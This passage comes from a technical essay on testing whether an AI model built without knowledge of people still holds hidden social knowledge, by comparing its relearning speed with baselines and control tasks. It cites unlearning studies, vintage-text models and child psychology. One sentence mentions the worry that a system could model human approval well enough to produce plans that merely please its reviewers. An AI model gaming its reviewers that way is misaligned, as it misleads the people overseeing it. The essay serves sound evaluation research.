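where a smaller *τ* means faster learning. Let *τ* be 100 for a model with relevant knowledge and 500 for a model without it. After 2,000 steps, the first model has practically reached its maximum and the second is at 98% of it, a difference too small to notice in a table of results. Yet the first model took 69 steps to get halfway and the second took 347. An auditor who set the threshold there would measure savings of 80%.

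Real learning curves often converge in this way, as they did when the lead of the symbol-trained networks shrank. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier work on finding objects in photographs, in which networks trained from scratch matched pretrained ones when given longer to train.

The scores are also so low that the benchmark may be too hard for both models. If they can solve hardly any of the tasks, even large differences in what they have learned will barely affect their scores. Testing both models on easier tasks at intervals during training would show whether the twin's knowledge of code gave it a head start.

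Talkie has little knowledge of code, but it can't serve as a baseline in an audit for knowledge of humans. Its training data is full of novels, court cases and newspaper stories, and its conversational version was trained on etiquette manuals and guides to letter-writing. It is useful to an auditor mainly because it is the largest example of a matched pair and its developers have been open about what went wrong.

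### A baseline that knows too much

One problem was leakage, meaning that the training data contained material the developers meant to keep out. Levine and colleagues print a conversation in which talkie correctly names Franklin D. Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and lists several New Deal laws, although its training data was supposed to end in 1930. (Their text attributes this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter model.) The larger model also had knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

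Leaking the tested knowledge into the baseline's training data can ruin a comparison. Suppose a restricted model reaches the threshold in 400 steps and a baseline without that knowledge would take 1,000, so the correct savings are 60%. If leaked text cuts the baseline's time to 500 steps, the auditor will measure savings of only 20% and may well attribute that to chance.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, developed a more systematic check for their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025 and compared how the model handled events before and after its cutoff. The first measure was surprise, calculated from the probability that the model assigned to a description of each event and its date:

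surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.235 for events before the cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise across the same decades. This suggests that the cutoff had worked for the most part, but an average can hide a small number of leaked facts. The second measure was therefore recall. Luo and colleagues described an event and asked the model what it was and when it happened, using 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. These are the shares of events for which a model gave at least some correct information that was not already in the question:

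| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned to follow instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, before instruction tuning | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, tuned to follow instructions | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The column for earlier events shows whether the test works. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on texts from nineteenth-century London, scored zero on later events, but this is no evidence that its data was free of leaks, because it also scored almost zero on events from its own period. Talkie's 0.9% on later events is much more informative, because its output included something correct about half of the earlier events.

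However, the two rows for talkie show that instruction tuning raised its recall of earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%. Some of this gain might have come from the modern models that helped with the tuning, but the base model probably already had most of the knowledge and was just bad at showing it. A recall test relies on a model's ordinary answers, so it can miss latent knowledge in the baseline for the same reasons it can miss it in the restricted model.

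An auditor could adapt the test to compare two subjects instead of early and late events. The baseline would answer questions about something it should know, such as how pumps fail, and questions in the same form about how people behave. Good answers about pumps and very poor ones about people would be better evidence that it lacks social knowledge than failure on the social questions alone. However, material is harder to sort by subject than by date, because an engineering report that explains why an operator ignored an alarm belongs to both subjects.

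The history models also show how leaks get in. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's anachronisms, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a publication on American mineral resources. An earlier version's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 appears to have come from the journal of the House of Representatives. Both publications started before 1913, and the filter used the year a series began instead of the year of each volume, so later volumes got through. Similarly, a collection labelled as technical could contain dedications, accident reports and customer complaints.

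Software that prepares the data can introduce leaks too. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems for transcribing scanned pages tend to insert modern facts into old documents. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and talk with it during its conversational training, which they say inevitably gave it some modern habits. After this training, the smaller version answered in bulleted lists. If an auditor used a language model to clean the baseline's data or grade its answers during training, knowledge of people could leak into the baseline the same way.

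Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting vocabulary. When they prepared example answers for TypewriterLM, a program rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the original historical passage nor on a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A similar rule could keep words for emotions and family relationships out of a baseline's training data, but it would be less effective at removing knowledge of people that a text conveys without such words.

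### A baseline that learns too slowly

Careful filtering tends to leave a model with less or worse data. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

Transcription errors greatly reduce a model's performance. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same old texts. For a given amount of computation, the machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Because the texts were the same, these gaps came from the quality of the transcriptions, not the subject matter.

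Suppose that data of this quality slowed a baseline's later learning in the same proportion, which nobody has tested. A restricted model with no knowledge of people takes 300 steps, and an equally able baseline would also take 300 without the slowdown, so the correct figure for savings is zero. With the cleaned transcriptions, the baseline would need about 430 steps, and the auditor would find savings of 30%. With the raw transcriptions, it would need 1,000 steps, and the auditor would find savings of 70%.

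A baseline can seem weaker than it is partly because of the test's style. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions as prose from the 1800s, where baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A baseline trained on technical manuals could likewise be slow on a chatty story about Ana's key because it is unused to the style. The auditor should write the social tasks in language equally familiar to both models, or teach both the style first.

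The harder problem is that removing text about people from the training data may also remove general ability. Stories and conversations teach a model about people, but they also teach it to follow a long sequence of events and to work out what a pronoun refers to. A baseline trained without them will probably be worse at both, and so will learn false-belief tasks more slowly. Better filtering can't solve this, because the same passages teach both the knowledge the auditor wants to remove and the general ability the baseline needs to keep.

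Talkie and its twin used the same amount of computation but differ in ability, and matching ability is more important for an audit. The auditor could train the baseline for longer, or on more data, until it matches the restricted model on tests unrelated to people. Models with equal scores on these tests may still learn at different speeds, so the auditor would also need to compare how fast they learn a second task unrelated to people.

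### The cost of a second model

A never-exposed baseline requires another full training run, and one baseline may not be enough. If the tested model and the baseline differ by 20%, the auditor needs to know how much two baselines would differ when only the random starting point changes. Gu and colleagues could do nine runs for each of their main comparisons because their models had fewer than a million parameters. The developers of a large restricted model are unlikely to train it even twice.

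Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper way to approximate a filtered model. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method to a trained model, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge without removing it. They then damage a copy of the suppressed model by mixing random noise into its parameters:

new parameters = (1 − *α*) × old parameters + *α* × *β* × noise

The number *α* sets how much of the old model to replace, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. When both are 1, the result is a new random network. The final step repairs the damaged copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model. This is meant to bring back the useful abilities, which the suppressed model still displays, without bringing back the suppressed knowledge.

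In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, models made with the strongest version of this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data. An auditor could in principle use the method to make a baseline from the restricted model itself. This baseline would keep much of the restricted model's general ability, which a baseline trained on other data tends to lack.

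The comparison works only if the method removes the knowledge completely. If some knowledge of people survives in the copy, both models will learn quickly and the auditor will conclude that neither knew anything. A teacher's predictions can pass on traces of knowledge even when the text itself is harmless. The auditor would also have to choose examples of knowledge of people to suppress without knowing what form it takes in the restricted model.

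The unlearning step can also damage the baseline. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method reduced the reference model's accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%, and another reduced it to 62%. When Lee and colleagues tried the full procedure on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88%. They think this happened because they did too little repair training, which used only a tiny fraction as much text as the model's original training.

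An auditor could also save money by training small versions of the restricted model and the baseline, measuring both, and extrapolating to the full size. Levine and colleagues trained their vintage and modern models in pairs at several sizes, which shows how the gap between them changes with scale. Extrapolation assumes that the effect of knowledge of people on learning speed changes in a regular way as models grow. If some of that knowledge appears only in larger models, the extrapolation will miss it.

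Developers who can build a baseline known to lack knowledge of people may still need to audit a restricted model, because that model has to be good at engineering and its data may be too varied for anyone to inspect. The baseline only has to learn new tasks about as well as the restricted model, so its developers can choose simpler data that they understand completely. Several audits could share one baseline if the models being tested had similar ability.

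### What to train it on

The most thorough approach is to train the baseline on no human-written text. It could instead learn from symbols generated by a program like the one Gu and colleagues started from, which had 28 rules, including ones for brackets, arithmetic, state tracking, simple logical inference and cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours).

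An auditor would want to leave out the language model that rewrote the program during their search. Gu and colleagues describe other recent work that uses no language model. A network learns by reinforcement to write programs for a simple universal computer, and gets better at producing output that a second network is only just able to learn. The process uses no natural data. The auditor could add measurements from telescopes and weather stations, simulations of machinery, or games a program has played against itself. Whether to include simulated agents like those in Rabinowitz and colleagues' grid world depends on what the audit is meant to find.

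Models trained this way have so far been tiny, and they can't read. This is less of a problem for structural tasks, because the auditor can turn the story of Ana's key into symbols, or teach both models a small language for objects, places and movements, and the events in the story will still determine the answer. Factual tasks are much harder to pose. A question about embarrassment is useless unless the baseline understands the word "embarrassed", and it is hard to see how anyone could teach it the word without teaching it something about embarrassment. The next section covers baselines that have had some related training, which partly avoid this problem.

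Critics of leaving people out of the data would say that even these data contain human influence, because people chose the rules, wrote the programs and decided which measurements to take. People are also bad at noticing their own assumptions, so developers who believe they have removed all human influence from a dataset have probably missed some.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a model contains no information about humans. It is a weaker objection to a comparison, which only measures whether one model has more of that information than another. If both models learned from the same engineering manuals, whatever the manuals reveal about their authors should speed up learning in both, so the savings reflect what the restricted model knows beyond that. But this also means the test can't detect anything about people that the restricted model learned from the manuals, and a capable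 model might have learned a lot.

Two baselines would help, one trained on carefully filtered text of the kind the restricted model uses and one trained only on symbols and measurements. Suppose the restricted model takes 300 steps to learn a task, the filtered-text baseline 400 and the symbol baseline 1,200. The restricted model then needs 25% fewer steps than the first baseline and 75% fewer than the second. As an estimate of the savings from knowledge of people, 25% is probably too low, because the filtered text still contains traces of people, and 75% is probably too high, because the symbol baseline is a weaker learner. If both assumptions hold, the true figure lies between the two.

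## Controls trained on similar material without the knowledge itself

A restricted model may learn faster than even a well-matched never-exposed baseline for two harmless reasons. It may have learned something related to the social task that isn't knowledge of people, such as how animals search for food. Its training may also have been more varied than the baseline's, which may have made it better at learning in general.

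The same ambiguity arises with people. A woman who speaks English and Spanish will probably learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, even if she has never heard Italian. Spanish resembles Italian, and she has had practice learning a second language. If we suspect she heard Italian as a small child, we should compare her with another speaker of English and Spanish who didn't.

A matched-history control is a model with the same kind and amount of training as the tested model, except that similar material replaces the knowledge in question. The filtered oracle models were only partly matched, because the one without Korean had learned one language and its counterpart had learned two.

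### Adoptees relearning Korean

International adoption provides a natural version of the comparison. Children adopted into a family that speaks another language soon start to forget their first, and as adults they report no memory of it. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, studied 29 Korean-born adults in the Netherlands whom Dutch-speaking families had adopted between the ages of three months and nearly six years. None had learned Korean since.

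The 29 controls were native Dutch speakers who had never learned Korean. They resembled the adoptees in age, sex, education, visits to Korea and the number of languages they knew, and 15 of them were siblings or partners of adoptees. Both groups took a test in which they chose from three possible translations for each of ten Korean words that babies often understand. The adoptees got 46% right and the controls 48%, so the adoptees showed no more conscious knowledge of Korean than the controls.

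Choi and colleagues then trained everyone on a distinction that Dutch does not make. Korean has three different consonants that all sound to a Dutch speaker like some kind of "t", and the Korean words for daughter, moon and mask differ only in which of the three comes first. In each of 13 sessions, spread over 10 to 12 days, participants heard 75 made-up words, chose the consonant that began each one, and found out whether they were right. The supporting information to a companion paper by Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, gives their accuracy on the trained consonants:

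| Test | Adoptees | Dutch controls | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.5% | 38.3% | 0.2 |
| Midway | 50.6% | 43.7% | 6.9 |
| After training | 53.4% | 49.7% | 3.7 |

Guessing would score 33%, and native Koreans scored 96%. Before training, the adoptees' answers were indistinguishable from the controls'. By the midway test the adoptees had improved by 12.1 points and the controls by 5.4, and the controls only came close to the adoptees' midway score at the end of the course. The adoptees were also ahead at midway on the matching "p" and "k" consonants, which neither group had practised. Korean listeners judged recordings of both groups and found that the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more.

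The gap had already narrowed by the end of the course. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adoptees perceived the sounds no better than their classmates after about two years of learning Korean. As with the fine-tuned programming models, a late test can miss a difference in learning speed.

These results alone can't show whether the adoptees remembered Korean or were better at learning speech sounds in general. The adoptees had learned two languages in succession, while most of the controls had grown up with one. A general advantage is plausible because Tremblay and Sabourin found in 2012 that bilingual and multilingual adults learned unfamiliar Hindi consonants better than monolingual adults, although all the groups had started at the same level.

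Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2018), in *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure*, tested this by training the same 58 people, none of whom had been exposed to Japanese, on a Japanese distinction between long and short sounds. The course again had 13 sessions and three tests. Both groups improved, and they did not differ significantly on any test.

This is good evidence that the adoptees had kept some knowledge of Korean itself, but it is weaker than it sounds. The adoptees' lead over the controls was no larger in Korean than in Japanese. It averaged 3.6 points over the three tests of trained Korean consonants and about 4 points over the three Japanese sound patterns. The timing is better evidence, because the lead in Korean opened up during training, and Choi and colleagues found no significant sign of this in Japanese. With 29 people in each group, though, they could easily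 have missed a small general advantage. The adoptees may also have tried harder at Korean than at Japanese. The two groups gave similar reasons for taking part when asked at the outset, but that doesn't entirely rule this out.

The advantage also depended on the task. In *Enhanced processing of a lost language* (Choi, Broersma and Cutler, 2015), the same adoptees and controls listened to pairs of words and decided whether the two were the same or different. The adoptees did no better than the controls with Korean or Japanese. Choi and colleagues think people can make such judgements by comparing sounds directly, whereas naming a consonant requires knowing the categories. Similarly, a social task that a model can solve by a shortcut could hide its knowledge of people.

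Hyltenstam, Bylund and colleagues (2009), in *Dominant-language replacement*, concluded that Korean adoptees in Sweden keep remnants of their first language. But according to Plantinga and colleagues' summary, the adoptees had an advantage only with the sounds of Korean. They scored below Swedes who were not adopted at judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical.

The Swedish evidence is less secure than the Dutch evidence. *Korean adoptees in Sweden* (Park, 2014) reports that adoptees who were relearning Korean perceived its sounds better than native Swedish learners did, but acknowledges a lack of statistically significant findings. If the pattern is real, a person can relearn one part of a language quickly but have no advantage in another. Similarly, a restricted model might relearn how people take turns in conversation much faster than a control, but learn about embarrassment no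 faster.

### A lost language in speech models

Adoption is not random, and adoptees' lives differ from other people's in many ways besides language. Plantinga and colleagues could avoid this problem because they chose the recordings used to train their speech-recognition models. Each model had 109.3 million parameters and learned to transcribe speech. The researchers used about 1,000 hours of speech in each of English, French and German.

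In the main example, a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates on French, it had lost almost all of its German. It predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time, barely above the 25.4% it would have scored by ignoring the recording and guessing from the preceding text. On French, it scored 93.6%, against 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

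Plantinga and colleagues then trained three kinds of model on German and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. The model that had lost its German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model that had switched from English to French. If we set the French-only model's time at 100, the other two follow:

| Training history | Relative number of steps to 70% in German |
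| --- | --- |
| French only | 100 |
| English, then French | 98.3 |
| German, then French | 85.7 |

The French-only model is a never-exposed baseline. The difference between it and the model that lost its German combines the effects of exposure to German, learning a language related to German, and switching languages. The English-then-French model is the matched-history control. It also switched languages, and English is in the same family as German, so the remaining 12.8% comes from German itself.

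The control was only 1.7% faster than the French-only model, so most of the original savings were specific to German. The related language and the extra variety together contributed very little. Each may have had almost no effect, or one may have offset the other. Switching a model to French from a language unrelated to German would distinguish these possibilities, but all three languages in the experiment were European.

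A randomly initialised network would again have been the wrong baseline. When the German-trained model first switched to French, which it had not been trained on, it reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer updates than such a network. This reduction was larger than the one it later showed when relearning German, which it had forgotten.

Looking inside the models was less informative than retraining them. Plantinga and colleagues compared how models with different histories internally organised 500 German recordings. Models that had lost their German still resembled German-only models more than French-only models did, by 8.3% on their scale. But the English-then-French control scored 6.3%, and the margins of error overlapped. The internal comparison could detect that a model had once learned a Germanic language, but unlike the relearning test, it could not reliably identify that language as German.

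Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between models to find where the advantage lay. The section that processes sound has twelve layers, each working on the output of the one below. The bottom four pick up simpler acoustic features, and the middle four represent individual speech sounds most clearly. The researchers swapped a block of layers from a model that had lost its German with the same block from a French-only model. They trained the two hybrids on French for 2,000 steps, changing only the edges of the transplanted block so that old and new layers would fit together. Then they trained both on German.

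If the advantage is in a particular block of layers, it should move with that block when the two models exchange it. Exchanging the bottom four layers left the smallest difference in learning speed between the models, which places most of the advantage in those layers. Plantinga and colleagues say in one place that this exchange removed a significant fraction of the advantage and in another that it removed all of it. They did the same operation on both models in each pair, so damage from the exchange should not explain the result.

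The location suggests that the surviving trace was fairly primitive. It seems to have consisted of features useful for hearing German rather than of German consonants and vowels, let alone words. An auditor might find something similar in a restricted model. Suppose the model was once trained on novels, and later training overwrote everything it had learned from them about people. It might still learn social tasks quickly because it had kept some familiarity with dialogue and first names. A matched-history control would confirm that the savings were a real trace of text about people, but they would still be poor evidence that the model could predict what anyone would do.

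The size of the savings also wouldn't show how much the model had learned. In the bottom layers, the internal trace of the first language was strongest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates on that language, and in three of the four language pairs it weakened slightly with further training. Similarly, the adoptees who had left Korea before they were six months old relearned its consonants as well as those who had stayed for at least 17 months.

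### Myrorak's element

Knowledge is easier to separate from familiarity with its subject when it is a single fact. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) invented 576 facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium, and taught them to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Each fact had eight possible answers, and Zhou discarded any fact for which the model ranked the right answer first before training.

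A model can have three different histories with respect to each fact:

| History | What the model learns about Myrorak and zoridium |
| --- | --- |
| LEARNED | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and its registry code is R-alpha |
| CONTROL | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and the element of something else, Dalooq, is zoridium |
| WRONG | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and its registry code is R-alpha |

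The CONTROL model sees both names as often as the LEARNED model does, in sentences of the same form, but nothing connects the two names. If it relearns more slowly, unfamiliar words can't be the reason. WRONG tests whether practice in answering questions about Myrorak's element makes any answer easier to learn. Zhou also rotated the facts between the histories in different training runs, so that each fact served as its own comparison and an unusually easy one could not favour one history.

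Zhou then trained every model on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made it forget much of what it had learned. After 100 steps, Zhou interrupted the stream and retrained each model on two newly worded sentences stating the correct fact. The main measurements come from 192 facts that Zhou had set aside while choosing the settings.

Zhou's measure starts from the share *p* of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of the total for all eight. It converts this share to log-odds:

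*L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The gain after *u* updates is the improvement over the model's own starting point:

gain(*u*) = *L* after *u* updates − *L* before retraining

Zhou averages the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and subtracts one history from the other:

advantage = average gain for LEARNED − average gain for CONTROL

The first subtraction removes any head start, and the second removes what any model would gain from the same lesson. The remaining advantage averaged 0.177 nats and was clearly above zero in all three runs. Nats are natural-logarithm units, so an advantage of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.19. If a lesson took the CONTROL model to a 50% chance of the right answer, it would take a LEARNED model with the same starting point to about 54%.

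WRONG gave no such advantage. In a second set of runs with all three histories, LEARNED beat CONTROL by 0.170 nats, while WRONG and CONTROL differed by only −0.002. Practice with the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. It could still have helped, because the WRONG model also had to unlearn a competing answer, queltrium, which may have cancelled out any benefit from practice. Zhou suggests that a future control should expose the model to the question without consistently teaching it another answer.

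To express the advantage as training time, Zhou measured how quickly the model learned 192 facts that were new to it. Half of them reached a 90% share of the probability within about four updates. The LEARNED model needed 0.69 fewer updates than the CONTROL model, a saving of roughly 18% of the time needed to learn a new fact. The percentage is rather uncertain because Zhou took no measurements between the second and fourth updates, so a saving of less than one update depends on interpolation. The saving also includes any head start the LEARNED model had, which comparing gains had removed.

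That head start was considerable because the forgetting was incomplete. When retraining began, the LEARNED model was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the CONTROL model, more than twice the advantage it then showed in learning. Zhou tried to erase this gap by overwriting the facts more aggressively, which reduced it to about 0.09 nats. But this left both models guessing and ruined their predictions of other text, so comparing them would have been meaningless. After two statistical adjustments for the remaining head start, the learning advantage was still positive in every run.

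Subtracting gains can mislead when a model still remembers a fact well. Before the stream of new facts began, the same calculation gave an advantage of −4.89 nats, because the LEARNED model had almost nothing left to gain. An auditor who relied on this measure alone could find negative savings in a model that openly knew the answers. Counting steps to threshold avoids this problem, but it includes the head start.

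Zhou originally planned to wait until models with the two histories behaved equivalently before comparing how they learned. Zhou tested this by measuring the distance between their answer probabilities, with a limit of 0.03. The distance never fell below about 0.042, but the limit was stricter than the ordinary variation between runs. Even models with the same history were 0.040 apart when they differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

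An auditor could make the same error, or the opposite error of mistaking ordinary variation between runs for a sign of knowledge. To avoid both, the auditor has to measure that variation before deciding how large a difference counts as evidence.

Zhou tested one small model with three seeds, on facts much simpler than an understanding of other people. But the experiment is the clearest example of using a matched training history to separate knowing a fact, in this case that Myrorak's element is zoridium, from having seen both words and from having practised the question.

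### Controls for knowledge of humans

An auditor could build several matched-history controls from one never-exposed baseline. Each would be a copy of the baseline with further training on a different subject, and all the copies would get the same amount of text in a similar style. One copy would simply get more technical text, to show what additional training does by itself. The others could learn about subjects that overlap with knowledge of humans:

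- **Animal behaviour.** A fox that didn't see a rabbit leave its burrow will wait outside an empty one. A model trained on such descriptions would learn about hunger, fear and limited perception, but not about promises or birthdays.
- **Games between artificial agents.** Programs that bluff or bid against each other act on hidden information, and may have to represent what an opponent believes about them. They have no bodies, feelings or customs.
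- **Institutions described without people.** A text might explain that a court suspends an order when it receives an appeal, or that a bank freezes an account after three failed payments. This would teach a model about rules and obligations without mentioning anyone's motives.

Suppose a restricted model takes 300 steps to learn a false-belief task and 300 to learn a task about what embarrasses people. With invented learning times for the four copies, the savings might look like this:

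| Further training of the control | Steps on false beliefs | Savings | Steps on embarrassment | Savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More technical text | 500 | 40% | 500 | 40% |
| Animal behaviour | 420 | 29% | 460 | 35% |
| Games between agents | 310 | 3% | 490 | 39% |
| Institutions | 450 | 33% | 430 | 30% |

The restricted model's savings on false beliefs range from 3% to 40%, depending on which copy it is compared with. It has almost no advantage over the copy that learned from games, so a general understanding of agents with hidden information would be enough to explain its speed on this task. But it learns embarrassment much faster than any of the copies. An auditor who saw this pattern would have good reason to look for text about people in the restricted model's training data.

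Comparing a model with a control leaves out any knowledge they share, so the choice of control determines what counts as knowledge of humans. If the auditor uses the animal control, an understanding of fear doesn't count, because animals feel fear too. Similarly, the speech experiment used English as the control language, so anything German shares with English did not count as knowledge of German.

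The right choice of control depends partly on what the restricted model's training data contained. If the data included thousands of simulated auctions, a control that learned from games is fair, because the restricted model could have acquired the same understanding without text about people. If the data contained nothing of the kind, learning only as fast as that control doesn't rule out latent knowledge of humans, since the restricted model's ability must have come from somewhere else, possibly from text about people. The amount of material matters for the same reason. A copy trained on a million games of bluff might learn false-belief tasks faster than a restricted model trained on a few hundred novels, and the comparison would then miss the restricted model's real knowledge.

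The auditor could create a counterpart to Zhou's WRONG history by training a copy on stories about people who always know where everything is, even when someone has moved it without their seeing. This copy would be familiar with names, kitchens and the form of the question, but not with false beliefs. It would probably be slow to learn the correct rule because it would first have to unlearn the wrong one, and that would exaggerate the restricted model's savings. Stories in which characters look in a randomly chosen place would avoid this problem and come closer to the control Zhou recommends.

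Material on each of these subjects can also contain knowledge of people. Writers describe animals with words such as "jealous" and "loyal", which carry human associations. Rules about pensions, working hours and public holidays show when people grow old, how long they can work and what they celebrate. Games that programs play against each other contain the least knowledge of people, provided that nobody describes them in ordinary prose, but a model learns nothing from them about the language of the test.

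The institutional control raises the hardest question about what counts as knowledge of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that models human approval well enough to produce a transit plan that merely suits its reviewers. A model that had read only planning regulations would know that a committee rejects plans over budget and prefers those with step-free stations. This is knowledge of what people approve of, even though no person appears in the text. An auditor using this model as the control would therefore subtract some of the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of such a system.

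## Comparison tasks from domains unrelated to humans

A never-exposed baseline is expensive to train and hard to match to the tested model. A cheaper control is to keep the restricted model and change the task. The auditor writes a comparison task that matches the social one in format and difficulty but has nothing to do with people, then trains a fresh copy of the restricted model on each task. If both copies reach 90% after about 300 steps, the model's speed on the social task needs no special explanation, because it learns other things of that difficulty just as fast. If the social task takes about 300 steps but the comparison task takes 900, something made the social task easier for this model, possibly hidden knowledge of people.

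This design controls for general learning ability because both copies of the model start with the same parameters. But the auditor still has to show that the social and comparison tasks are equally hard, and that the model has no special knowledge of the comparison subject.

### What has to match

If an irrelevant factor slows learning on the comparison task, the social task will look suspiciously fast and may cause a false alarm, while a factor that speeds up learning on the comparison task can hide real knowledge of people.

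| Feature | Example of a mismatch | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | The social task asks for one word, the comparison task for a sentence | False alarm |
| Length | The comparison stories are twice as long | False alarm |
| Vocabulary | The comparison stories use words from the model's technical manuals | Missed knowledge |
| Reasoning steps | The comparison story states that a record is out of date, but the model has to work out what Ana missed | Missed knowledge |
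| Answer options | The wrong answer in the comparison task is obviously silly | Missed knowledge |
| Chance level | The comparison task has four possible answers instead of two | False alarm |
| Starting accuracy | The model starts at 30% on the comparison task and 50% on the social task | False alarm |
| Distance from the model's own field | The comparison task comes from the field the model was built for | Missed knowledge |

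Chance level is the easiest of these to correct. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from *n* options, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n*

Suppose the social task has two answer options, the comparison task has four, and the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. To score 90%, it has to know 80% of the answers on the social task and 86.7% on the comparison task. If the share of answers it knows, *k*, grows as 1 − *e*^(−*t*/100), where *t* is the number of training steps, that takes 161 steps on the social task and 201 on the comparison task. The auditor would find savings of 20% on the social task, although the model learned both tasks at the same rate. The auditor can avoid this error by setting both thresholds at 80% of answers known, which means 90% accuracy with two options and 85% with four.

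Starting accuracy is trickier. The test should include stories in which the character sees the change. Otherwise a model could pass by assuming that the character is always mistaken, a weakness that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions. If half of the stories are of this kind, a model that always names the object's real location and a model that guesses both score 50%. But the first model would have to unlearn a fixed response, so the auditor should compare starting accuracy on each kind of story separately. If the model starts higher on the social task, the auditor should not make the comparison task easier to compensate, because the head start may come from knowledge of people.

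### Beliefs and photographs

For more than thirty years, psychologists have struggled with the same matching problem in trying to determine whether children who fail false-belief tasks have trouble understanding minds or trouble with any task that has the same structure. Zaitchik-Samet (1989) devised the best-known comparison, the false-photograph task, for pre-school children in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, and published it the following year under the name Zaitchik.

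In one of the puppet shows, Bert puts a toy duck on a bed and photographs it, and Ernie then moves the duck to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its front hidden and asks where the duck is in the picture. In the matching belief story, a boy leaves his marbles on his bed, and his mother puts them in a toybox while he is out of the room. Four-year-olds answered correctly 89% of the time for beliefs and 67% for photographs. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that young children had difficulty with representations in general rather than with minds.

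The belief version also asked whether the boy knew where his marbles were now, a question earlier research had found helpful. To check whether this question caused the gap, Zaitchik-Samet added two helpful questions to the photograph version and tested another 26 four-year-olds. The children scored 94% on beliefs and 72% on photographs, so the extra question probably did not explain the gap.

In another control, which involved no representation, children dropped one toy down a tube and left a second stuck at the top, then said where each toy was. Three-year-olds got 70% of these questions right, compared with 25% on a photograph task. Zaitchik-Samet took 25% as the chance level for the tube task, but each question appears to have had only two possible answers, top or bottom. That would make chance 50%, which the children still exceeded, but by a much smaller margin. Their 25% on photographs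 was well below chance because most of them consistently described the current scene.

Leslie and Thaiss (1992), in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, gave both kinds of task to autistic children, who did very poorly on the belief tasks but made few or no mistakes on the picture tasks. In a second study, autistic children did better with an incorrect map than with a false belief, while typically developing four-year-olds found the belief easier. Leslie and Thaiss took these results as evidence for a specialised mechanism for understanding beliefs, which autism damages. An auditor who compares a social task with a non-social one reasons in the same way. Because the learner is the same and the tasks are supposedly equally hard, the auditor concludes that any difference in performance must come from the subject matter.

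Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, objected that the tasks are not equivalent. The photograph is out of date but not false, since it correctly shows where the duck was when Bert took it, whereas Ana has a false belief about where her key is now. This objection applies less well to the map result, since people normally use a map to find out where things are now.

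Experimental evidence also suggests that the tasks draw on different abilities. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave closely matched versions of the tasks to 66 children aged three and four. The tasks were about equally hard on average, but 28 children passed only one. Another 21 passed both, close to the 18 or 19 expected if the two results were unrelated.

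In a later experiment, Perner and colleagues told children to look at the back of the photograph when asking about it, which raised accuracy from 35% to 67%. Telling them to look at the doll with the false belief had little effect (28% and 33%). Young children's main problem with the photograph seems to have been working out which scene the question was about. Perner and colleagues also tried to match the wording of the two questions by asking "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?" Accuracy on the belief question was 8% with this wording and 53% with the ordinary one, so questions with matched wording can still differ greatly in how natural they are.

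### A more tempting wrong answer

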